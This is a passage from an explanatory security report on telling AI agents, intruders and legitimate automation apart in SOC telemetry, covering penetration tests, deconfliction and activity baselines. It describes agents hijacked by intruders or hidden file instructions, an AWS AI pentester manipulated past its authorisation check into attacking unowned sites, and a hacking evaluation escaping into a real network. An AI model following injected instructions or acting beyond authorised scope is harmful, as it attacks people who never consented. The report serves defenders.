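The tests also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when it is easiest to identify. Windows lists the IP address at the other end of a connection but not the name of the service. Agent Detector gets the name from the DNS cache, a temporary store of names the computer has recently looked up. The entry can expire while the agent is still connected, and the cache then no longer identifies the service.

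Canale and Soulis tested how long a tool could identify the AI service behind an open connection, using agents connected to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. These services share addresses with unrelated websites, so an address alone is weak evidence of which service is in use. In each of three runs, every agent held one connection open for six minutes while the tool scanned every 15 seconds. All 12 connections lasted the full six minutes, but after 295 seconds the tool could not identify the service behind any of them. It lost OpenAI soonest, identifying it for 55 seconds in one run, ten seconds in the next and not at all in the third.

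In normal use, Agent Detector scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that keeps such a connection open. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, which remain identifiable after the cache entry has gone, but the tool can still miss an agent that connects to them only intermittently. One synthetic agent made a call every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. In 40 scans at random intervals, the tool reported it 15 times (38 per cent).

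Continuous logging would help with both problems, because Sysmon can record a name when a program looks it up. It would not help with an agent that reaches its model through a relay, a go-between server with an unfamiliar name. Agent Detector missed such an agent in every run. The two behavioural rules caught it, but they would also have flagged its twin.

### From unapproved agents to intruders

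Canale and Soulis wanted to find AI agents that employees use in good faith but without approval. These employees have no reason to disguise the agents, so knowing the product or the remote service is usually enough to identify an agent. They write that an endpoint detector cannot stop a determined local administrator from hiding one.

The argument's logic applies unchanged to intruders. The remedy works much less well against them, because an intruder's program can match a legitimate program's identity as well as its behaviour.

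Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's credential for the patching tool and adds a malicious package to the next batch of updates. On Tuesday night, the tool logs on to the usual 200 servers with its usual service account and installs software, as it does every week. The package is new, but so is much of what the tool installs in a normal week. Until the package runs, the servers' telemetry may contain nothing unusual for an ordinary update. If both β and ι match those of an ordinary update, a detector that uses both will classify the two runs the same way.

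Intruders have reason to seek out such tools. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Deployment Tools*, an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that access to one may let an attacker run code on every connected system. Its examples include Microsoft Intune and AWS Systems Manager. The matching advice for defenders, in MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Adversary Abuse of Software Deployment Tools* (2025), is to look for deployment software that starts scripts from unusual consoles. Each organisation can list the programs, accounts and times it expects. This could catch an intruder who uses the tool clumsily, but the Tuesday intruder uses the expected program and account at the expected time.

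James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) explains why the timing matters. It observed that someone with a stolen password "is a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned". But a thief's activity comes on top of the owner's, so it may show up as unusual hours, frequency or volume. People who misuse their own access are harder to detect because they may add no extra activity. If the intruder started an extra patch run on Thursday, the SOC could notice it. Adding a package to Tuesday's run instead leaves the number of runs unchanged, which makes the intruder look more like an employee misusing legitimate access.

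Coding agents present a similar problem. Suppose a company has approved Claude Code, and an intruder who controls a developer's laptop starts the installed copy and tells it to look for cloud keys. The program, its publisher and the service it contacts are all approved. Agent Detector would identify the product correctly and mark it as approved. The same would happen if the developer had started the agent and it was then diverted by instructions hidden in a file.

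An intruder can also run the agent on their own machine and send only its commands to the victim's computers. Those computers then don't connect to a model service, so defenders have no connection to check against a list of AI services.

| Two programs to tell apart | Can behaviour match? | Can software and remote service match? | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home-made agent and a script that contacts a package index | Yes | No | The remote service |
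| The patching tool's normal run and the Tuesday intruder's | Yes, until the package runs | Yes | Who asked for the change, and what the package contains |
| Claude Code run by a developer and by an intruder | Yes, for many tasks | Yes | Who gives the instructions |

In the last two cases, the SOC needs to know who started the work and who approved it. A verified identity for each person and job could supply part of that information, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had stolen the credential behind it.

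### How close a twin has to be

Legitimate automation that behaves exactly like an intruder may be rare. The examples in the test were scripts written for the purpose, and Canale and Soulis accept that real build tools differ from agents in timing and volume. A detector could use those differences, and could work well where they are large.

When attacks are rare, though, a near-twin causes almost as much trouble as an exact one. The precision formula can be rearranged to show how large a difference the SOC needs:

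odds that an alert is real = (π / (1 − π)) × (R / F)

The last fraction is how many times as common the suspicious pattern is among hostile sessions as among harmless ones. If ten sessions in a million are hostile, a pattern that is 100 times as common among them gives a precision of only about 0.1 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the pattern would have to be about 100,000 times as common. A difference that looks decisive in a test of 21 programs could therefore be nearly useless in a SOC.

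Intruders also deliberately make their activity resemble legitimate use. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) describes "living off the land", in which intruders use the tools already on a system so that their activity blends in with normal use. It adds that many organisations have no established baselines, which makes intrusions hard to separate from normal use. An employee with an unapproved agent has no such reason to blend in, so close resemblance to legitimate use may well be more common among intrusions than among the agents that Canale and Soulis were looking for.

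### What timing, order and purpose add

The two behavioural rules were crude. They checked only which programs had started which others and whether a connection was open, so their failure says little about detectors that use more detail. A language model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, for example, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. Canale and Soulis count such patterns as behaviour and agree that a detector might use them to separate real agents from real automation, but they did not test one. They cite a system called AgentPrint that identified which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.)

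Better timing data could therefore make behavioural detection of unapproved agents workable, but it helps much less against intruders. If the SOC learns from the traffic that Claude Code is running on a developer's laptop, it still doesn't know whose instructions the agent is following. And if the agent runs on the intruder's own machine, the stream from the model never crosses the victim's network.

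The order of events helps when an intruder's sequence is unusual, but in the Tuesday example the patching tool performs its usual steps in their usual order.

Knowing the purpose of an action would settle many cases, but telemetry doesn't record purpose. An analyst can look for it in a change request or in the instructions a developer gave an agent. This may well give the right answer, but it relies on more than behaviour.

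### The step that the job never takes

A stronger objection is that an intruder wants something the legitimate job doesn't provide, and must eventually act differently to get it. Intrusion detection began with a similar idea. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* starts from the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of system use.

A provenance graph maps what happened on a computer, with programs and files as points and actions such as reading or writing as links between them. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) claims that an intrusion's graph "must differ from that of a valid execution" if the system records every security-related interaction with the kernel, the core of the operating system. By that reasoning, the whole chain of actions would look abnormal even though a single action may look normal.

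This objection shows that behavioural detection is still useful in many cases. The Tuesday intruder's package has to do something once it is on the servers. If it opens a connection to the intruder or starts copying a database, the SOC can detect that the servers are not behaving as they do after a normal update, although by then the package may be on all 200 of them. The objection also supports Hutchins's proposal to act on behaviour that legitimate software rarely shows.

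An intruder's behaviour may not stand out even when it differs from a legitimate job's, because legitimate jobs change too. A new software release can produce files, programs and connections that the SOC has never seen. The detector has to separate the one malicious change from all the harmless ones, which is hard because attacks are rare. The difference may also go unrecorded, since few organisations record every interaction with the kernel on every machine.

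Sometimes legitimate automation and an intrusion differ only in which account receives the data. Suppose a nightly backup job reads every file on a server and sends a copy to a storage service. An intruder could change the destination to a similar account of their own and receive all the data. The job would make no extra reads or connections, and the volume and timing could stay the same. A behavioural detector would miss the change, but a rule that checks the destination's name would catch it. If the intruder stole the storage account's password instead, even the destination would stay the same.

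*ProvAgent* (2026) tested a detector that combines the two kinds of evidence by learning what behaviour is normal for each identity. The test used a dataset of recorded activity, with harmless-looking actions added to the attacks, a disguise that had fooled several earlier detectors. The detector's performance stayed stable. According to the paper, harmless actions look suspicious when they don't suit the program that performs them. But the Tuesday intruder doesn't need this disguise, because installing new software on 200 servers is normal for a patching tool.

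## Authorised penetration tests and defenders' own agents

An authorised penetration test is a real attack carried out with the owner's permission, so a rule that raises an alert about one has worked as intended.

Microsoft's scheme would class such an alert as a benign positive, so a rule's measured precision falls as it catches more of the test. Suppose a rule raises 50 alerts in a month, of which 30 come from a test, 19 from the patching tool and one from an intruder. Its precision is 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if the SOC leaves the test out. The test is more useful for estimating recall, because the testers can list every step they took and the SOC can check which ones raised an alert.

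### How an autonomous test works

Horizon3's NodeZero tests internal networks from the position of an attacker or malicious insider who already has access, according to *Internal Pentesting with NodeZero*. It finds and exploits weaknesses, and moves between machines by attacking credentials, searching exposed data and bypassing security controls. It can run commands on a remote host or copy the credentials stored there. The telemetry would probably show failed logons while NodeZero guesses passwords, then successful logons from a machine that has never used those accounts, then new programs starting on the machines it enters. Hopper, the lateral-movement detector tested at Dropbox, could flag some of these logons because the credentials change as NodeZero moves between machines.

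XBOW tests web applications, so much of its activity appears in web server logs. XBOW recommends that new customers start with a limit of 250 requests a second, or 15,000 a minute, compared with the 360 calls a minute made by the deployment in the earlier example. Eight hours at XBOW's limit would add 7.2 million requests to the logs. When XBOW finds a serious flaw, a separate agent can investigate how much further an attacker could get. On the "Deep" setting, this agent logs in to other services with credentials it has captured and moves into neighbouring systems.

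AWS Security Agent also tests web applications. According to AWS, it first signs in through a browser and then runs several specialised scanners in parallel. One sends requests to find parts of the application that may be vulnerable, and another reads the source code if the customer supplies it. Reading code leaves no entries in the application's own logs, and it may let the agent reach a weak point with few failed attempts.

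### Recognising a test

The customer and the tester normally agree which systems the test will cover and when it will run. XBOW lets customers restrict tests to business hours, when staff can watch the traffic and deal with problems, or to off-hours, when a slowdown would affect fewer users. Fewer SOC analysts may be on shift during an off-hours test.

Vendors publish the network addresses their tests come from. XBOW's *Access requirements* also lists two domains that customers should expect to see in their logs and inside attack strings. XBOW uses one of them for callbacks, the connections a vulnerable system makes to the tester when an attack works.

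A web request can also carry an identifying header, which is a line of extra information. XBOW advises customers to choose a header with a secret random value, which it then adds to the requests it sends during a test. The customer's web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, can let these requests through, and the security team can find them in its logs. XBOW considers this safer than trusting its IP addresses, because a rule that trusts an address admits all traffic from that address.

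Some headers are public. Aikido, another testing company, tells customers in its help page *IP Addresses for Pentest* to look for requests labelled "aikido-pentest-agent". That is good enough for sorting a log, but an attacker can copy the label. Escape, which also sells automated tests, warns in *Firewall Configuration* that headers can be faked and that port scans carry none, and it advises customers to combine its header with a source address or a shared secret.

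A dedicated account for the tester also helps. XBOW recommends one with an ordinary user's permissions and warns that sharing a production account confuses the audit trail, since the log then mixes the tester's actions with an employee's.

These signs are most reliable at the start of a test. Once NodeZero has taken over a server and found an administrator's password, its next logon may come from that server under the administrator's name, with no web header. As the test gains more access, its traffic looks more like a real intruder's, and the SOC may have to rely on the tester's own log of what it did and when.

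### Where permission ends

Suppose a company agrees to a test of 200 servers between 22:00 and 04:00, run from one machine with one test account. Four alerts arrive that night.

| Time | Source and account | Target | In the tester's log? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:10 | Test machine, test account | Server in scope | Yes | The test |
| 23:25 | Test machine, test account | Payroll server, out of scope | Yes | The test has gone beyond its scope |
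| 23:40 | Test machine, test account | Server in scope | No | Someone else may be using the test machine |
| 00:15 | Another server, an administrator's account | Server in scope | Yes | The test has captured the account |

A filter that trusts the test machine would hide the two alerts that most need attention, the payroll alert and the one missing from the tester's log. It would also let through the 00:15 alert, which the tester's log explains. The company authorised particular actions against particular systems, and a filter on the source can't check either the action or the system.

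AWS tries to enforce authorisation before a test begins. Its agent will attack only domains whose ownership the customer has verified, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. The customer verifies ownership by changing a DNS or HTTP record, according to AWS's *Enable penetration test*. Changing either record normally requires control of the domain.

IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that a researcher got around the verification check and could then direct the agent at websites the user did not own. The researcher also found that the agent tested more aggressively than intended. The owner of a website targeted this way would see traffic from a well-known testing product, perhaps one they also use, but the traffic would still be an unauthorised attack.

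IANS's experts advise companies to enforce scope and authorisation outside the model. For example, a firewall around the agent could block connections to any system not on the agreed list. This would work even if someone had persuaded the model that another company's website was a legitimate target.

AI developers need similar limits when they measure how well their models can hack. Suppose a mock target has a route to the internet and the model gets into a real company's systems. The company has not authorised the intrusion, so an alert about the model is a true positive for its SOC, even if the developer authorised the evaluation and meant no harm.

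Permission for a test can also be limited to one organisation. In a 2023 exercise called SILENTSHIELD, a red team (a group that imitates real attackers) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into a large federal agency and used the agency's trusted connections to reach a machine at a partner organisation. CISA notes that few tests cover such routes, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements. The partner's security operations centre would need its own contact for the test to find out that the intruder was a tester.

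Permission to test also expires, but tools that testers leave behind may keep working. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team that got into another organisation through a web shell, a program that lets someone run commands through a web server. The web shell was left over from an earlier vulnerability disclosure programme, in which an organisation invites outsiders to report flaws. If the SOC had permanently exempted the web shell as test activity, it would have missed anyone who used it later.

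### Deconfliction step by step

When the SOC can't tell whether an alert belongs to a test, it has to ask. This is deconfliction, and a typical sequence has five steps:

1. An analyst treats the alert as real and notes the time, source, target, account and action.
2. The SOC sends these details to a contact whom the organisation named before the test. It does not accept a claim of testing from the attacker, since GTG-1002's operators made the same claim to Claude.
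3. The contact compares the details with the testers' log and, if the log is unclear, asks the testers.
4. If the details match an authorised step, the SOC labels the alert as part of the test and keeps it.
5. If they don't match, the SOC responds as it would to any intrusion, and the contact pauses the test so that the testers' activity doesn't confuse the investigation.

The SOC also has to decide whether to contain the activity while it waits for an answer. Isolating one employee's laptop does little harm if the alert turns out to be a test, but isolating a production server could do more damage than the test would have. For a production server, it makes sense to call the contact first, provided the contact answers within minutes.

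Some tests are kept secret from the defenders. Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's (ECB) framework for testing financial companies with realistic attacks, a small control team inside the company manages the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says nobody else should know about it, because defenders who expect an attack can't show how they would handle an unexpected one. If the control team improperly reveals details to the defenders, the company may not receive its attestation that the test took place.

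The control team therefore needs a way to follow what the defenders are doing without telling them why. The team lets the defenders investigate and escalate as if the attack were real, and intervenes only if their response would have an unwanted effect on the business or involve outsiders when that isn't feasible. The ECB's examples include shutting down critical servers and filing a police report. In such cases the team pauses the test and discloses as little as possible so that it can resume later.

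Deconfliction can also expose a real intruder. During SILENTSHIELD's final phase, CISA's team compared suspicious events with its own activity. Any event it had not caused pointed to unexpected behaviour on the network, or possibly to a real adversary. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw its team had used for initial access, though its report doesn't make clear whether this happened at the same agency.

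Deconfliction helps only if the SOC asks whether suspicious activity is part of a test. In the five months before CISA's team told the target agency's SOC about the exercise, the SOC submitted no deconfliction requests. The agency's endpoint software had detected several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but reading its alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. System administrators had also spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the SOC's knowledge.

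### Whether to silence the alerts

Suppose a week-long test repeats 60 attack steps on many servers and raises 600 alerts. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. The SOC could avoid that work by silencing the alerts, but then it wouldn't learn which steps its rules can detect. It might also silence alerts caused by a real intruder that week.

Testing companies often ask customers to relax their defences. Kaseya's *Permitting access for the Agent (allowlist)* explains that tests may produce less detailed results if security controls block them. XBOW normally pauses when it meets a web firewall that hasn't been set up to admit it. It also suggests turning off account lockouts during a test, if possible, because failed logins could interrupt it. These changes help the tester find flaws, but while lockouts are off, a real intruder can also keep guessing passwords. The customer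 can let test requests through a firewall and still record them and raise alerts in the SOC.

Leaving all the alerts on also carries risks, because test alerts lengthen a queue that may already be too long. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, describes CISA red team attacks on two organisations. At the government organisation, endpoint software raised low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team, but the SOC did not respond. CISA found that thousands of false positives, some with higher severity, had obscured these alerts. ITPro's *The perfect SOC* adds that the SOC closed one alert about the red team as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server.

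The other organisation, in the water sector, took two, ten and 20 minutes to isolate the three workstations that the red team had entered. This was a success for the defenders, but it would have ended the test early, so staff who knew about the exercise gave the red team a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the intrusion. From there the team reached a gateway to the industrial network, where the defenders detected it again. A company can therefore keep automatic blocking on, record how quickly it works, and then give the testers a new starting point behind it.

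A compromise is to keep the rules running and retain every alert, but have software label those that belong to the test so analysts can concentrate on the rest. A CrowdStrike marketplace listing for NodeZero describes this feature as automatic tagging of detections during a test. If the software labels 588 of the 600 alerts in the example, analysts have 12 left to investigate, which takes two hours.

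If software labels every alert during a penetration test as test activity, it will also mislabel alerts caused by a real intruder who is active at the same time. It is safer to require each alert to match an entry in the tester's log by time, source, target and account. Some genuine test alerts will then go unlabelled, for example because two clocks are out of sync, but an analyst can resolve those through deconfliction with the testers.

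The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires testers to describe their attack steps and techniques in advance. Its *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that, after the test, defenders search all their logs for each step to find any that left records but raised no alert. In the example, perhaps 36 of the 60 steps raised an alert, 15 left only records, and nine left no records. The SOC could write new rules for the 15, but it would need more telemetry to detect the other nine.

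The drawback of labels is that an analyst who sees that an alert belongs to a test has no reason to investigate it, so the test measures the detection rules but not how analysts respond. At both the federal agency and the government organisation, the software raised alerts and the staff failed to act on them. An earlier test went even worse. CISA (2023) found that an organisation with mature defences did not notice its red team even when the team tried to provoke a response.

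The SOC could hide the label on a random 30 of the 600 alerts until an analyst had reached a verdict. This would take about five hours. If analysts dismissed 20 of the 30 as harmless, the SOC would know it had a problem that better rules alone could not fix. Someone who knew about the test would have to be on call in case an analyst was about to shut down an important server.

Frequent automated tests can also make recall look higher than it is. CISA found that the defenders in SILENTSHIELD were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and that a team using different ones evaded nearly all of their detection rules. Similarly, a company that runs the same testing product every week may end up with rules that detect that product well but miss other techniques.

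### Defenders' AI agents

AI agents that investigate alerts are becoming common in SOCs. In a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, 39 per cent of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Many SOCs may be using AI without much control. ITWeb's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 79 per cent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow.

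These agents can add a great deal of activity to a network. According to Dropzone's survey, 55 per cent of alerts are never investigated. An agent that took on all of them would increase the number of investigations to about 2.2 times the previous level. Brett Candon of Dropzone told ITPro that the company's agent collects evidence at machine speed and can run several investigations at once.

Whether a defender's agent causes false positives depends on how it gathers evidence. An agent checking whether a suspicious program is also running on 500 other machines contacts only one system if it searches a central log store. If it logs on to all 500 machines instead, it exceeds Splunk's detection threshold of 30 hosts in five minutes and looks like an intruder mapping the network. Investigators also copy a computer's memory to look for malicious programs, which a rule against credential theft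 could flag because the memory may contain passwords.

Agents that respond to alerts can also set off false alarms. If an agent locks 40 accounts over suspected password theft, the log shows one powerful account disabling 40 others within moments. An intruder might do the same to keep the staff out. If some of the locked accounts belong to automated jobs, those jobs may keep trying to log in, and the failed attempts can trigger a rule for password guessing. ITWeb also warns that a badly designed automatic response will isolate the wrong server "very efficiently".

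A defensive agent's alerts can even feed on themselves if the agent also investigates those. Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day from other causes, and each investigation raises an average of r new alerts. If r is below 1, the total is:

total alerts = 100 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.2, the SOC receives 125 alerts a day, and with r at 0.5 it receives 200. If r reaches 1, each investigation creates at least one more on average, and the queue keeps growing until someone intervenes. The SOC can prevent this by attaching a case number to each of the agent's queries and not opening a new investigation when an alert matches one of those numbers. It should still keep the alert, in case someone else is using the agent's account.

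Conventional security tools, including the undocumented scanner that Yang and colleagues found, have already caused false alarms of this kind. An AI agent that chooses its own queries would be harder to document in advance than a scanner with a fixed schedule.

Candon recommends giving agents read-only access for collecting evidence. This would prevent mistaken lockouts and server isolation. It would not reduce alerts caused by bulk queries, and an account that can read data on every machine would still be useful to an intruder.

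SILENTSHIELD shows how an intruder can take over a defensive tool's access. The agency being tested used a service account to scan its Solaris servers for vulnerabilities. On each server, the account ran a command to obtain administrator rights without specifying the command's full path, which let CISA's team insert its own program and capture the account's password. The password gave the team unrestricted privileged access to the whole Solaris part of the network. Anyone using it could log on to one server after another and look much like the regular scan. To tell the difference, the SOC would have to check whether the logons came from the scanner's address and whether a scan was scheduled for that time.

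## Baselines of normal activity

An analyst needs to know the source address and schedule of the regular Solaris server scan to distinguish it from an intruder's activity. Software can do part of this check automatically if it keeps a baseline, a record of past activity that it uses to judge whether new activity is normal or unusual.

### How a baseline works

Whoever sets up a baseline first chooses the entity it describes, such as an account, a host or a job, and then the features to record, such as the number of database tables an account reads in an hour or the addresses it connects from. The software records these features for a learning period, often about a month, and then scores new activity by how much it differs from the recorded activity.

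For counts, a common score is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new count, μ is the average of the past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. A rule might raise an alert when z is above 3.

Names and addresses can't be averaged, so the software can instead use a first-seen rule, which applies the earlier test for new hosts to any recorded value. Sumo Logic, which sells log-analysis software, gives the example of users listing the AI models available in AWS's Bedrock service. Browsing the models in AWS's web console creates the same record, so alerting on every occurrence would produce too many alerts for analysts to review. The rule instead builds a baseline over a set period, then raises an alert when a user lists the models for the first time.

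Suppose a backup account reads 500 tables at 02:00 every night and does nothing for the rest of the day. In 30 days it produces 720 hourly counts. The count is 500 in 30 of those hours and zero in the other 690. The average is 20.8 and the standard deviation is 99.9, so the backup has a z-score of 4.8 and raises an alert every night. If the counts followed a bell curve, a score that high would occur less than once a century.

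A smaller backup would have the same problem. If an account does the same amount of work in a fraction p of hours and none in the others, its z-score while working is √((1 − p) / p), regardless of the amount. This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.1, so a baseline that ignores the time of day will flag any such job that runs for only one or two hours a day.

Keeping a separate baseline for each hour solves this problem. The backup's past counts are all 500 at 02:00 and all zero at 14:00, so σ is zero at both hours and the formula would divide by zero. The software therefore needs a minimum σ, here 5.

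| Activity | z, ignoring the hour | z, per hour | First use of this account at this hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tables at 02:00 | 4.8 (alert) | 0 | No |
| 500 tables at 14:00 | 4.8 (alert) | 100 (alert) | Yes (alert) |

A first-seen rule for table names would miss the afternoon reading, because the account has read all 500 tables before. But it would raise an alert whenever a developer added a table and the backup copied it.

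A month of logs contains 720 hourly counts, but an hourly baseline has only 30 for each hour of the day. The patching tool runs only on Tuesdays, so it needs a separate baseline for each hour of the week, and each of those has only four or five counts. An hourly baseline also flags a backup that starts an hour late. If the log uses universal time and jobs follow the local clock, every job appears to move by an hour when daylight saving time starts or ends.

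### Scheduled jobs with their own accounts

Baselines work best for automation that runs on a schedule, does much the same work each time and has its own account. Many of the jobs that trigger the most false alerts meet these conditions. A baseline for the patching tool could remove most of its false alerts and still flag the tool's account if it logged on to 200 servers on a day when no patching was scheduled. An exception for the tool would suppress that alert too.

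A baseline also adjusts to each account and time of day, which a fixed rate limit can't do. Reading twenty tables in an hour would be normal for a backup account at 02:00, but would have a z-score of 4 for the same account at 14:00.

### Amazon GuardDuty

GuardDuty is AWS's service for detecting intrusions in customers' cloud accounts. AWS's *Finding details* explains that a machine-learning model compares an account's API requests with past behaviour, including who made each request, with what kind of program and from which network. GuardDuty keeps profiles for the account as a whole, each identity, and individual storage areas and databases.

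An analyst who opens an alert can see which features were unusual and how often the account normally performs that kind of activity. GuardDuty classifies activity as frequent if it happens daily to weekly, infrequent if it happens a few times a month, and rare if it happens less than once a month. A job that renews certificates every quarter would therefore be classified as rare.

To detect bulk theft of stored files, GuardDuty counts read requests over the past 24 hours. If a thief runs the usual 02:00 copying job at 14:00 instead, the daily total doesn't change, but it doubles if the thief runs the job a second time. However, AWS lists the time of an action among the details an alert may mark as unusual.

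According to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*, GuardDuty's model estimates how probable each request is. Unlike a first-seen rule, it can therefore accept something a user has never done before if it fits their normal work. AWS claimed that this model, introduced in 2021, reduced alerts about anomalous account activity by more than half on average. AWS published no figure for missed intrusions alongside that claim, so the reduction isn't evidence that the model catches as many intrusions as before.

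Amazon GuardDuty analyses only activity that occurs after a customer switches it on, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*. A company with five years of cloud logs therefore still starts without a baseline. Amazon Detective, a companion product, gives analysts up to 12 months of past activity, which would help them recognise a quarterly certificate job.

GuardDuty can also keep baselines for calls to AI models. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* gives three examples of a deviation: a previously unseen address, an unfamiliar type of program, and a model that the identity has never used. A team that moves its application to a newly released model meets the last condition on the first day. AWS rates these alerts as low severity. GuardDuty raises an alert for unusual volumes of text only when other signals are also unusual, which should prevent some false positives when an application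 has a busy day.

### Microsoft Defender for Identity

Defender for Identity monitors domain controllers, the servers that check logins and hold the list of accounts in a Windows network. Its learning periods vary by alert, as Microsoft's list of classic alerts shows. The VPN entry in the table comes from Microsoft's *Other security alerts*.

| What the alert detects | Learning period |
|---|---|
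| Queries that list users and groups over a protocol called SAM-R | Four weeks for each domain controller |
| Unusual additions to privileged groups | Four weeks for each domain controller |
| Network mapping through internet-name lookups | Eight days |
| A forged login ticket with weaker encryption than usual | Five days |
| An unusual VPN connection | 30 days, with at least five connections by that user |
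| A query about a decoy account | None |

For the SAM-R alert, the product learns which computers make which queries. An inventory tool that lists all users every night should become part of the baseline, while the same query from a clerk's laptop would stand out. The alert does not trigger during the first month, while the product is learning. An alert on a decoy account needs no learning period because nobody has a legitimate reason to look the account up.

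The condition for VPN connections leaves out some regular automation. A job that connects once a week makes four or five connections in 30 days, so it would often fall short of the minimum.

Microsoft lets customers shorten the wait before some alerts start by lowering the alert's threshold. Several alerts then start immediately or ignore what the product has learned. A test mode lowers the threshold for all adjustable alerts for up to 60 days, and Microsoft warns that some of the resulting alerts will concern legitimate activity. It also advises care where many machines share an address, as they do behind a VPN, because the lowest threshold for some alerts removes the filter that accounts for shared addresses.

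These settings may have changed since Microsoft wrote its list. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would move the classic alerts to a new detection platform between mid-December and early January, and promised better accuracy (Microsoft, 2025).

### Unusual is not the same as hostile

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the classic case against relying on baselines in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about machine learning in network intrusion detection. They observed that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to examples it has already seen. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as a possible attack, even though past records cannot include every harmless event that might happen next.

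They also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an analyst needs to know. A detector reports that an account has done something new, but the size of the deviation doesn't settle whether it is an intrusion. The standard advice in AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* illustrates the gap: "If this activity is unexpected, your credentials may be compromised." The customer still has to find out whether anybody expected the activity, which they had hoped to learn from the alert.

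Because hostile sessions are so rare, most alerts would be false. If harmless sessions followed a bell curve, about 0.13 per cent would still have a z-score above 3. In the earlier organisation, with ten hostile sessions among 1,000,000 a day, the rule would raise about 1,350 false alerts a day, and its precision would be 0.7 per cent even if it caught all ten. Real activity has far more extreme values than a bell curve, as the backup example shows, so there could be many more false alerts.

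Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow kind of attack and to understand why a particular feature should reveal it. GuardDuty does some of this by linking each anomaly to a stage of an attack. It rates an unusual request to list resources as low severity and an unusual request to copy a database as high severity. These ratings help analysts decide what to read first, but a new backup job that copies a database can also trigger a high-severity alert.

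### New jobs and emergency changes

A new job has no history, so the detector can either flag it or leave it unwatched while learning what the job does. If a company starts 20 jobs a month and each has a 30-day learning period, about 20 jobs are unwatched at any time.

Established jobs also change. If a company has 1,000 scheduled jobs and each changes noticeably once every 90 days, those changes produce about 11 alerts a day even with no intruder present. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes almost two hours.

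Emergency changes are harder for a baseline to handle. For example, a software maker releases a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, and the patching tool installs it on all 200 servers at 15:00 on a Friday. Measured against the baseline, this is among the most unusual activity the tool has ever produced. The SOC can't simply dismiss the alert, because an attack is also more likely than usual that afternoon. An analyst with access to the change request could close the alert in a minute, but the baseline contains only past activity and has no record that the change was approved.

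### Shared accounts and short-lived machines

If several jobs use one account, the baseline describes their combined activity. Suppose a data-migration tool shares the backup's account and reads 400 tables at 14:00 on half of all days. The average and standard deviation for that hour are now both 200. A thief who reads 500 tables at 14:00 gets a z-score of 1.5, compared with a z-score of 100 when only the backup used the account, and no longer triggers an alert. Separate accounts would restore the alert, but the company would have to create and maintain them.

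Build machines have the opposite problem. Each one may exist for only 20 minutes, so it never completes a 30-day learning period. The usual solution is to attach the baseline to something that lasts longer, such as the pipeline or the cloud identity its machines run under. GuardDuty's identity profiles would suit this, though each new machine may still use an IP address that is not in the profile.

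Pooling also loses detail about individual machines. If 40 machines share one identity and their combined activity varies by a few thousand requests an hour, an intruder who controls one of them can hide a similar number of requests in that variation.

### Agents that take a different route each time

A script that makes the same report every night leaves nearly the same records each time, but an AI agent given the same task may leave different ones. A language model's word choice is usually partly random, so the agent may run a different command from the one it ran the night before. That command produces a different result, which affects what the agent does next.

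A baseline of complete action sequences would suit a long-running agent badly, because small variations accumulate over a run. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of choosing its usual action at each step, about 35 per cent of its ten-step runs would follow the whole usual sequence. For 30-step runs, the share would be about 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that each choice is independent, which real choices are not.

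Baselines built on counts also become less sensitive when an agent's activity varies from night to night. If the agent reads 100 tables on half of all nights and 500 on the others, the average is 300 and the standard deviation is 200. An intruder who adds 400 reads to an average run reaches a z-score of only 2. If a script read an average of 300 tables each night with a standard deviation of 5, the same addition would reach a z-score of 80.

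The failed runs in *Beyond Function Calling* ranged from long series of tool calls to early exits. Because these runs covered different tasks, they don't measure how much one agent varies on a single task, which a SOC would need to know to set σ.

The SOC may do better with features that depend on an agent's task rather than the commands it chooses. The reporting agent should need the sales data and a folder for the finished report, so opening the payroll database would be unusual. This approach suits an agent with one fixed job, but a developer's coding agent gets a new task several times a day, and next week's task may legitimately require a system it has never touched. Its behavior may also change overnight when the supplier replaces the model, making much of the old baseline out of date.

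### An intruder inside the baseline

A baseline treats everything that happened during the learning period as normal, including any intrusion. Suppose a thief already has the backup's account and reads 500 tables at 14:00 on three of the 30 days. The formula for the backup's own z-score applies again, with p as the share of days on which the thief was active. Here p is 0.1, so the score falls from 100 to 3, which no longer exceeds the limit. If the thief does the same thing after the learning period, the software raises no alert.

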